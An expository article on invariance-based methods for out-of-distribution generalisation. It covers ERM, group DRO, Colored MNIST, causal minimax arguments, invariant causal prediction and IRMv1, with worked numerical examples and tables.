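# Learning from mildly shifted training environments to predict under strong shifts: invariance-based methods and their limits

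## Training environments, and three ways a test shift can exceed them

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of making a predictor work on data that differ systematically from its training data. Most machine learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution, but in practice they often do not. For example, a self-driving car trained in some cities has to drive in others, and users' tastes change after a recommender is deployed. Researchers also call the problem domain generalisation when the training data come from several distinct sources and no data from the place of use are available in advance. Invariance-based methods address this case by looking for relations between input and label that hold in every training source, in the hope that these relations will also hold when the data differ much more.

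The field's stock example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels did not include "cow". The researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained on images from ten locations misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap.

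*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment about classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by separating green pictures from beige ones. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one and 90% in the other. Green then predicts "cow" to different degrees in the two countries, while the animal's shape is equally predictive in both. This difference suggests that the background is an unreliable cue. Shuffling the two collections together before training, as is common practice, discards this information.

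### Environments, risk and two ways to train

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a hospital, a camera or a year. Many papers say "domain" instead. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

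If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The training data come from a small set of environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, while the predictor may later meet any environment in a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Its out-of-distribution risk is the largest risk in that larger set:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

Taking the maximum over environments has drawn criticism. Arjovsky (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, so two predictors that do equally badly there get the same score even if one is worse everywhere else. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, add that the worst case is often needlessly conservative,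 since nobody expects an adversary to pick the real test environment. An average would avoid both criticisms, but it requires a probability for each possible environment, which is rarely available, whereas the maximum requires only a description of the possible environments.

Ordinary training takes no account of environments. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the data and minimises the average loss, which for training sets of equal size amounts to

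$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f).$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps the environments apart and minimises the risk in the worst of them:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from the goal of a low risk on every mixture $\sum_e q_e P_e$ of the training distributions, where the weights $q_e$ are non-negative and sum to 1. This is equivalent to seeking a low risk on the worst training environment, because the risk on a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_e q_e R^e(f)$ of the separate risks, which never exceeds the largest of them.

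That protection can substantially improve accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, and treated each combination of bird and background as a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network trained with ERM until it fitted the training set perfectly had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Group DRO, with training stopped early to prevent a perfect fit, reached 86.0% on the worst group. However, the test images came from the same four groups as the training images.

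### Stable and unstable features

A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) call $X_S$ stable if $P_e(Y \mid X_S)$ does not depend on the environment $e$, and $X_U$ unstable if $P_e(Y \mid X_U)$ does. Papers also call stable features "invariant" or "causal", and unstable ones "spurious" or "environmental".

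Whether a feature is stable depends on which environments are under consideration. A feature may be stable across $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ but unstable across $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, and training data can only test stability across $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$. A predictor that uses only stable features will also usually do worse in any one environment than a predictor fitted to that environment, because it ignores the information that unstable features carry about the label.

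It helps to ask which part of the distribution changes. Any joint distribution factors as $P_e(X,Y) = P_e(X)\,P_e(Y\mid X)$: how often each input occurs, times how the label depends on the input. In covariate shift only $P_e(X)$ changes. For a target distribution $P^*$, the risk is then, as Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, write it,

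$$R^{*}(f) = \int \ell(y, f(x))\, P_{tr}(y\mid x)\, P^{*}(x)\, dy\, dx .$$

The labelling rule $P_{tr}(y \mid x)$ stays the same as in training, and only the distribution of inputs changes. A predictor that has learned $P(Y\mid X)$ correctly stays optimal, provided the training data covered the inputs that now occur. Predictions can be poor in regions with few or no training examples, or when the model is too small to fit all regions at once.

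In concept shift, $P_e(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input requires a different prediction. More data from the training environments cannot fix this. Label shift, a change in how common each label is, usually changes $P_e(Y\mid X)$ too. For example, if a disease becomes rarer, a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to have it.

Arjovsky notes that in the cow example, shape identifies a cow perfectly in every photograph, whereas background does so only about 90% of the time. With unlimited photographs, including some from beaches, ERM would therefore learn shape even from a single country. Real networks rely on the background because data are finite and green is easy to learn. A more severe test would use an unstable feature that, in training, predicts the label better than the stable feature does.

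### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built such a test from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, which is the one to predict. Finally, they colour the image red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that with probability $p_e$ they use the other colour. The two training environments have $p_e = 0.1$ and $p_e = 0.2$, and the test environment has $p_e = 0.9$.

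Two simple rules mark the extremes of what a network could learn. One uses only colour, predicting 1 for red and 0 for green. Colour disagrees with the final label in a fraction $p_e$ of cases, so this rule's accuracy is $1-p_e$, which is 90% and 80% in the two training environments and 10% at test. The other rule uses only the digit and predicts its preliminary label. The second step flips that label with probability 25% in every environment, so this rule is 75% accurate in all three.

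This is concept shift. Take a red 3, where the colour suggests label 1 and the shape suggests label 0. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that its label is 1 as

$$\frac{0.25\,(1-p_e)}{0.25\,(1-p_e) + 0.75\,p_e},$$

which comes to 75% for $p_e = 0.1$, 57% for $p_e = 0.2$ and under 4% for $p_e = 0.9$. The image is the same each time.

ERM learns the colour rule because its accuracy averages 85% over the two training environments, compared with 75% for the digit rule. Combining the two rules does not reduce the error further. When colour and shape disagree, as in the red 3, colour is more often right in both training environments, so the best rule always follows colour.

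Group DRO also favours the colour rule, which errs on 20% of images in its worst training environment ($p_e = 0.2$), while the digit rule errs on 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild technical conditions, the solution of a worst-case objective over training environments is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. Group DRO is in effect ERM with different weights, and no choice of weights helps here because the colour rule has the lower error in each training environment. Networks trained with ERM or group DRO do rely on colour, and they score far below chance at test.

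The label noise makes the task hard. Without it, the digit rule would always be right, and ERM would find that rule given enough data, as in the cow example.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

The reason both methods fail is easy to see geometrically. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, a distribution is a list of probabilities, one for each pair $(x,y)$, and can be plotted as a point in space. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) illustrates this with a three-valued input and a two-valued label, so every environment is a point in six dimensions. The mixtures of two training environments form the line segment between their points. Mixtures of three form a triangle, and in general the mixtures fill the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the training points.

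Interpolation means that the test distribution lies inside this hull, and extrapolation means that it lies outside. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that neither word has a single agreed meaning. Some researchers apply them to individual inputs. In that sense, almost every prediction on high-dimensional data is an extrapolation, since a new image, for example, nearly always lies outside the convex hull of the training images. From here on, both words refer to distributions.

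In Colored MNIST, the environments differ only in the colour disagreement $p_e$, so they all lie on one line. A mixture that takes a share $\lambda$ from the environment with $p_e=0.2$ and the rest from the one with $p_e=0.1$ has colour disagreement $0.1 + 0.1\lambda$, which covers the range from 0.1 to 0.2 as $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Group DRO correctly guarantees the colour rule an accuracy of at least 80% throughout that range, but the guarantee does not extend to $p_e = 0.9$, which lies on the same line, seven segment lengths beyond 0.2. Writing this value in the same form would require $\lambda = 8$, and so a weight of $-7$ on the environment with $p_e=0.1$. Risk extrapolation is a method that builds on such negative weights.

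### Stronger, reversed and new shifts

A test environment can lie outside the hull in three ways, distinguished by the shift's direction and strength. Direction is which aspect of the distribution changes between environments, and strength is how much it changes.

- **Same direction, stronger.** The aspect that varied in training varies more, but the unstable feature still points the same way. In Colored MNIST, colour might disagree with the label 40% of the time.
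- **Same direction, reversed.** The aspect that varied in training moves so far that the unstable feature's relation to the label changes sign. The actual test environment of Colored MNIST, with 90% disagreement, is of this kind.
- **New direction.** Something changes that was constant across all training environments. The label noise might rise from 25% to 40%, for instance, while colour behaves as it did in training.

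The accuracy of the two rules in each case follows from the construction.

| Environment | Colour disagrees with label | Label noise relative to digit | Colour rule | Digit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 25% | 90% | 75% |
| Training | 20% | 25% | 80% | 75% |
| Test: same direction, stronger | 40% | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| Test: same direction, reversed | 90% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Test: new direction | 10% | 40% | 90% | 60% |

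Once colour disagrees with the label more than 25% of the time, the colour rule is less accurate than a predictor that ignores colour. This happens well before the correlation reverses. Up to 50% disagreement, the colour rule is weak but still better than chance. Beyond 50% it is worse than chance, and giving colour even a little weight pushes predictions towards the wrong label. A stronger shift can also be harmless if it makes colour more reliable. If colour disagreed with the label only 5% of the time, the colour rule would score 95%, and a predictor that ignored colour would score 20 points lower.

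A stronger shift can greatly increase error without any reversal. Jalaldoust and colleagues construct a task in which the label depends on ten binary causes plus random noise that flips it 20% of the time. Another variable records whether the label was flipped, and this record is wrong 1% of the time in one training environment and 2% in the other. A rule that uses the record along with the causes errs at most 4% of the time in training. At test, the record is wrong half the time, so it carries no information, and the rule's error rises to 49%. A rule that uses only the causes errs 20% of the time in all three environments.

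When features are unbounded, a test shift can increase a rule's error without limit. In Arjovsky's linear example, $X_1$ is standard Gaussian noise, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus standard Gaussian noise, and $X_2$ equals $\beta_e Y$ plus standard Gaussian noise. Training uses $\beta_e = 10$ and $\beta_e = 20$, where $X_2$ predicts $Y$ much better than $X_1$ does. Under squared error, the linear rule with the lowest average training risk is roughly $0.18X_1 + 0.054X_2$. Its average training risk is about 0.18, while a rule that uses $X_1$ itself as the prediction has a risk of 1 in every environment. The first rule's risk rises to about 41 at $\beta_e = 100$, a stronger shift with no change of sign, and to about 277 at $\beta_e = -200$, the reversal that Arjovsky considers.

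In both of these examples, and in Colored MNIST, the training environments already contain evidence of what will go wrong. The unstable feature predicts the label slightly better in one environment than in the other, and a method could use this difference to discard the feature before the shift grew. The training environments contain no such evidence of a shift in a new direction. In the last row of the table, the digit rule, which was stable in training, falls to 60% while the colour rule stays at 90%. Nothing in the two training sets shows whether the label noise can rise above 25%. The same problem arises if the unstable feature happens to predict the label equally well in both training environments. If $p_e = 0.1$ in both, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, would class colour as a shortcut that the data do not expose, and the later jump to 0.9 would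 also count as a shift in a new direction.

### Why every method needs an assumption

No method can do well on every possible test distribution. For any classifier $f$, however it was trained, there is a possible environment in which the correct label of every input $x$ differs from $f(x)$, so $f$ is always wrong there. If $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ includes such an environment for every classifier, then every classifier has the worst possible out-of-distribution risk, and more data or more training environments don't help. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore treat assumptions about how training and test environments are related as a precondition for any guarantee. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more abstract setting, where a learner trains on one region of the input space and is tested on another.

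Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ encodes what one believes about future shifts. ERM fits the belief that test data will resemble the pooled training data, and group DRO fits the belief that they will be some mixture of the training environments. Invariance-based methods allow much stronger shifts but require that some relation stays the same under all of them. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) uses the usual form of this assumption, in which the label depends on a subset of the inputs through a mechanism that is the same in every environment.

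Arjovsky argues that any such assumption should hold at least approximately in real problems, and should be strong enough that a suitable algorithm generalises better even when it holds only approximately. Strengthening an assumption to meet the second requirement makes the first harder to meet. For Colored MNIST, the assumption is that the label matches the digit's shape 75% of the time in every environment, however colour relates to the label. If so, the digit rule has an out-of-distribution risk of 25%, and no shift in colour can raise it. If the label noise can rise to 40%, that risk is 40%, and no measurement in the two training environments would have shown the difference.

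## Why a causal relation can survive arbitrarily strong shifts

Invariance-based methods rely on some relation between inputs and label holding in unseen environments, and the usual reason to expect this is causal. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) starts from the intuition that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on its inputs. If the inputs shift, the mechanism that turns them into the label should stay the same, whereas a relation that runs from an effect back to its cause usually changes.

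### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its direct causes, or parents, and from noise:

$$X_j = f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j, N_j).$$

The noise terms $N_j$ are independent of one another, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. Working through the equations in causal order generates one example.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and the altered model generates a new environment. An intervention might fix a variable at a constant, change the size of its noise, or change how strongly it depends on its causes. Changing the equation for $X_j$ usually changes the distribution of the variables that $X_j$ affects, but never the distribution of its causes.

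All this assumes that one equation can change while the others stay the same, a property known as "modularity". Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) note in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that economists discussed it as early as 1944 under the name "autonomy".

### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the argument with a model of three variables:

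$$X_1 = \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, least squares gives

$$\hat Y = \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2 .$$

The effect gets ten times the weight of the cause because it differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1, whereas the cause differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10. This rule has a mean squared error of $10/11$, or about 0.91, compared with 10 for the causal rule $\hat Y = X_1$.

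Now suppose that an intervention changes the equation for the effect to $X_2 = cY + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$. The causal rule does not use $X_2$, so its error stays at 10. The error of the least-squares rule becomes

$$\frac{1000(1-c)^2 + 10(11-10c)^2 + 100}{121}.$$

| Equation for $X_2$ at test | Error of least squares | Error of causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ + noise, as in training | 0.91 | 10 |
| $0.5\,Y$ + noise | 5.9 | 10 |
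| $2Y$ + noise | 15.8 | 10 |
| noise only | 19.1 | 10 |
| $-Y$ + noise | 70.3 | 10 |

The causal rule protects against strong shifts, but its error in the training environment is eleven times that of least squares. Least squares is still better for any $c$ between about 0.31 and 1.79, so a moderate shift is not a reason to switch to the causal rule. Outside that range, the error of least squares grows without limit as $c$ moves further away.

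As in the earlier linear example, the error also rises when the relation strengthens without changing sign. When the $Y$ term in $X_2$ is $2Y$, $X_2$ carries more information about $Y$ than it did in training, but the least-squares weights were fitted to the old scale.

### The minimax argument

The example follows a general pattern. Let $S$ be the set of direct causes of the label, so that $Y = f(X_S, N_Y)$ with $N_Y$ independent of $X_S$. Suppose that no intervention changes this equation or its noise. Given the values of $X_S$, the distribution of $Y$ then depends only on $f$ and $N_Y$, so $P_e(Y\mid X_S)$ is the same in every environment, however much the interventions change the inputs. Peters and colleagues point out that interventions may even change which inputs cause which others.

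The set has to contain all the direct causes, and indirect causes cannot replace them. If $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $Y$, an intervention on $B$ changes the relation between $A$ and $Y$.

For linear models, the result is that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error:

$$b_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_b \; \max_{e} \; \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big],$$

where $e$ ranges over all interventions on the inputs. This is the form in which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, give it. The three-variable example shows why it holds. If an intervention fixes $X_1$ at $a$ and $X_2$ at $b$, a linear rule $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ has the error

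$$\big((1-w_1)a - w_2 b\big)^2 + 10 .$$

Suitable choices of $a$ and $b$ make this error arbitrarily large unless $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. The causal rule is therefore the only linear rule with finite worst-case error.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a version that also covers nonlinear rules. For any environment, we can construct a partner environment in which $X_S$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution but the remaining inputs are independent of both. Those inputs don't help predict $Y$ in the partner environment, so no rule can have lower error there than the causal rule, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]$. The causal rule has the same error in both environments because it uses only $X_S$. Any other rule's error in the partner environment is therefore at least as high as the causal rule's error in the original, so its worst-case error over all environments cannot be lower than the causal rule's.

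The proof requires the partner environments to be among those that might occur. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, turn this requirement into a condition that does not involve causes. A stable feature $h(X)$, which may be a nonlinear function of the whole input, meets their controllability condition if every environment has a modified version, also in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, in which the full input carries no more information about the label than $h(X)$ does. If the condition holds, predicting $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h(X)]$ is the minimax solution.

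Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A studio can reproduce the wind and the lighting and put the same dog in front of a green screen, so that only the dog's appearance helps identify it. If $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ includes such studio pictures, a classifier that relies on appearance alone is optimal. If it includes only animals photographed in their natural habitats, the background always adds information, so discarding it is a mistake. If it includes photographs taken in total darkness, even the animal's appearance is no longer a stable feature.

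Several features may be stable at once, and a constant feature is always stable. Koyama and Yamaguchi show that the right choice is the stable feature with the greatest mutual information with the label, provided that some stable feature meets the controllability condition and all stable features are functions of a single stable feature.

In the three-variable example, the condition fails if $c$ can only lie between 0.5 and 1.5. $X_2$ is then informative in every possible environment, and the worst-case error is 5.9 for the least-squares rule and 10 for the causal rule, so the causal rule is no longer minimax. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily strong, so full protection is often too conservative. Their method, anchor regression, protects against shifts of bounded strength.

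The causal rule can predict better than a rule fitted to the pooled data on average as well as in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a model in which each environment has its own coefficient for the effect, drawn independently at random. If the coefficients have mean zero, the pooled rule is never better than the causal rule on average over new environments. If the mean is not zero, the causal rule is guaranteed to be better on average only if the coefficients vary enough between environments.

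### Invariant causal prediction

The argument so far assumes that we know the direct causes. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced, tries to find them from data. The full set of direct causes must have the same relation to the label in every training environment, so any set of inputs whose relation to the label changes between environments cannot be that set. The linear version of the method has four steps.

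1. Take a subset of the inputs, starting with the empty one, and regress the label on it.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted labels, in each environment.
3. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares only the means and variances of the residuals. Reject the subset if the test fails at level $\alpha$, for example 5%.
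4. Repeat this for every subset, and return the inputs that belong to all the subsets that passed.

If the true set of direct causes passes its test, the intersection in the last step contains only direct causes. The test wrongly rejects the true set with probability at most $\alpha$, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every input returned is a direct cause. This guarantee holds however many subsets one tests, and it doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions changed.

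The procedure's output depends heavily on how the training environments differ. The table shows its output for two environments of the three-variable example, assuming unlimited data. The baseline has $\sigma^2=10$ and $c=1$.

| Difference between the two environments | Subsets that pass | Intersection | Passing subset with lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | empty | $\{X_1,X_2\}$ |
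| Variance of $X_1$ rises to 20 | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1,X_2\}$ |
| $c$ rises to 2 | empty set, $\{X_1\}$ | empty | $\{X_1\}$ |
| Both of these changes | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ |
| Variance of $X_1$ and noise variance of $Y$ both rise to 20 | none | empty | none |

When only $c$ changes, the label has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes and the intersection is empty, even though $\{X_1\}$, the only other subset to pass, predicts much better. This caution helps avoid false causal claims, but a predictor with no inputs is of little use. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, observe that the method easily returns the empty set when there are too few interventions. Adding environments can only enlarge the identified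 set. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear Gaussian models, the method recovers all the direct causes if, for example, each input has an environment in which an intervention fixes that input alone at a value other than its usual mean.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues want good predictions rather than a list of causes, so they use the passing subset with the lowest validation error, shown in the last column of the table. When only the variance of $X_1$ differs between the training environments, this subset includes $X_2$ and has an error of 0.91 in both, but the error rises to 70.3 or more if the sign of $c$ later flips. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) shows that keeping an effect such as $X_2$ is safe if the new environment changes only inputs that the training interventions also changed. Under some further conditions,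 the stable set that the paper's method targets is the largest set of inputs whose relation to the label carries over to the new environment.

The method also identifies few causes in real data. Peters and colleagues analysed records of 4,739 US school pupils to find what causes a pupil to obtain a bachelor's degree. They split the records into two environments by distance from the nearest four-year college. Of 8,192 possible subsets of inputs, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two inputs had an effect whose confidence interval excluded zero: the test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

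A yeast experiment checked the method's results against interventions held out of the analysis. The data covered 6,170 genes, with 160 measurements of unmodified yeast and 1,479 of strains that each lacked one gene. The method returned only eight cause-and-effect pairs that a deletion strain could test. Six were correct, compared with about 9% for random guessing, and no competing method got more than two of its top eight right. This is good evidence that the pairs the method returns tend to be causal, although eight is a small sample. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method also rejected most inputs as causes, which hurt prediction because it led to large errors in the weights of the true causes.

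### What breaks the argument

**Interventions on the label.** If the equation for $Y$ changes, the direct causes no longer predict $Y$ in the same way. This happens in Colored MNIST if label noise rises from 25% to 40%. When the change occurs between training environments, typically no subset passes and invariant causal prediction returns nothing, which is at least a warning. If the practitioner knows that the change affects at most a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any subset whose relation to the label holds in all the others. When the change first occurs at test, it is a shift in a new direction and cannot be detected from the training data.

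A change in the amount of noise does less harm than a change in the relation itself. Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise variance of $Y$ change within a finite range, because the best prediction from the direct causes stays the same even though its error varies. Invariant causal prediction is stricter and requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment. It rejects even the correct subset in the last row of the table, which corresponds to the two training environments from Arjovsky and colleagues' example.

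An unobserved direct cause of the label acts as harmless noise if it is unrelated to the observed causes and its distribution never changes. If its distribution shifts between environments, the shift has the same effect as an intervention on the label.

**Hidden causes shared by inputs and label.** Suppose that $X = H + N_X$ and $Y = X + H + N_Y$, where nobody observes $H$ and all three of $H$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the general formula for what least squares finds instead:

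$$\beta_{\text{causal}} + \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,H)\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the effect of $H$ on $Y$. In this example the result is 1.5, because a high $X$ suggests a high $H$, which raises $Y$ further. An intervention that sets $X$ directly breaks that link. If it sets $X$ to $a$, the least-squares rule has an error of $0.25a^2 + 2$, while the causal coefficient keeps its error at 2. The causal coefficient is thus still the safe choice, but regressing on the direct cause no longer finds it. The regression coefficient also varies with the environment: it falls to 1.2 if the variance of $N_X$ rises to 4, so the test would reject $X$ although it is a direct cause.

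Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test for such cases. Coefficients pass if they give the residuals the same distribution in every environment, even if the residuals depend on the inputs. In the example, only the coefficient 1 passes, because with any other value the variance of $N_X$ affects the residuals. However, regression cannot produce the candidate coefficients here, and a brute-force search over them takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

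Peters and colleagues show that even when these conditions fail, the original method returns only direct or indirect causes of the label, never its effects, given unlimited data and no exact cancellation between causal paths. This only partly protects predictions, because the relation between an indirect cause and the label breaks when an intervention acts on a variable between them.

### Too many subsets, missing labels and pixels

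With $p$ inputs there are $2^p$ subsets to test. The 13 attributes in the school data gave 8,192 subsets, but 30 would give more than a billion. Peters and colleagues reduce this number by screening the inputs first. For each yeast gene, they preselected ten candidate causes and tested subsets of at most three. The guarantee then also requires that the screening kept every true cause.

A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset of the inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even for linear models whose covariances are known exactly. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the number of inputs. This result concerns the hardest cases, and they also propose a method that is efficient when the dependence among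 the variables has a simple enough structure. The method adds to pooled least squares a penalty that is heaviest on inputs whose inclusion could make predictions differ between environments. Under suitable conditions, raising the penalty moves the solution continuously from the least-squares rule to the causal one, so a user can choose how much accuracy in the training environments to give up for protection against shifts.

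*Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) extends invariance learning to environments where many labels are missing because they are expensive to collect. The method predicts the missing labels with a model, then uses the examples with known labels to correct the training objective for that model's errors. Its guarantees for selecting the right inputs and estimating their coefficients depend on the share of labels missing and the average error of the predicted labels. In tests that included predicting bicycle rentals, the method reduced prediction error as long as the average error of the predicted labels was moderate.

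None of these methods suits images. A 28-by-28 digit has 784 pixels and therefore about $10^{236}$ subsets, too many to search. The main obstacle, though, is that causation presumably acts between the objects in front of the camera and not between pixels, as Arjovsky and colleagues argue. Even an unlimited search over subsets would not find the stable feature, because a cow may stand anywhere in the picture and no fixed set of pixels corresponds to its shape. A method for images has to construct that feature from the pixels during training, as invariant risk minimisation aims to do.

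## Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction selects a subset of its inputs, so it cannot help when no subset is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns the stable feature instead. They split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. (They use "classifier" for regression too.) IRM aims to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

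### The two-level problem

As an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)=\min_{w'} R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ in each training environment } e.$$

The constraint requires that no other classifier on the same representation has a lower risk in any training environment. Minimising the sum of the risks then favours accurate predictors among those that satisfy the constraint. Without this sum, a representation that ignores the input would often be an acceptable solution, because the best constant prediction is the same in all environments with the same average label.

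In the three-variable example with $\sigma^2=10$ in one training environment and $\sigma^2=20$ in the other, no classifier is optimal in both environments if $\Phi$ keeps both inputs. The best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are $\tfrac{1}{11}$ and $\tfrac{10}{11}$ in the first environment but $\tfrac{1}{21}$ and $\tfrac{20}{21}$ in the second. If $\Phi$ keeps only the cause $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in both.

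The problem is hard because it has two levels. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier on top of it in every environment, and any change to $\Phi$ changes those classifiers. Lopez-Paz, one of the method's four authors, adds in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the problem is non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution.

### What the constraint equalises

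Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier on a representation predicts the expected label given the features. A classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$$

for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. For a label that is 0 or 1, the expected label is the probability of a 1, so the environment provides no further information about the label once the features are known.

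For numerical labels, IRM allows the spread around the expected value to change between environments, so it accepts $X_1$ in the example above, which invariant causal prediction rejected.

The condition also differs from the one behind many domain adaptation methods, which look for features whose own distribution $P_e(\Phi(X))$ is the same everywhere. Those methods would reject $X_1$ here, because its variance doubles between the environments. Matching feature distributions can also do harm when the label frequencies differ. Suppose half the examples have label 1 in one environment and 90% do in another. A classifier on matched features predicts label 1 equally often in both. If it is always right in the first environment, it must be wrong on at least 40% of examples in the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues put its accuracy there at 20% at most, but the correct bound is 60%.)

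A refinement matches the distribution of the features within each label, $P_e(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$, across environments. This could solve Colored MNIST, where the proportions of digits and labels are the same in every environment. It can fail if the proportions of digits change, even if the relation between shape and label stays the same.

### From the ideal problem to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the two-level problem with one that ordinary gradient descent can handle, which they call IRMv1. They first turn the constraint into a penalty:

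$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e).$$

Here $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier $w^e_\Phi$. It turns out to be a bad one. In the three-variable example, let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of the effect gets through, and let $w=(1,0)$, which uses only the cause. The ideal value is $c=0$. When $\sigma^2=10$, however, the best classifier for any other $c$ is

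$$w^e_\Phi=\left(\tfrac{1}{11},\ \tfrac{10}{11c}\right).$$

Least squares compensates for a small $c$ with a very large second weight. The distance therefore grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero, but is zero at $c=0$, so gradient descent would move away from the solution. Adding regularisation to the regression does not fix this.

A better penalty avoids computing $w^e_\Phi$. Under squared error, $w$ is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, so one can measure by how much it violates them:

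$$D_{\text{lin}}=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(X)Y]\,\big\|^2 .$$

In the example this equals $100c^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum in the right place.

| $c$ (share of the effect let through) | Distance between classifiers | Violation of normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
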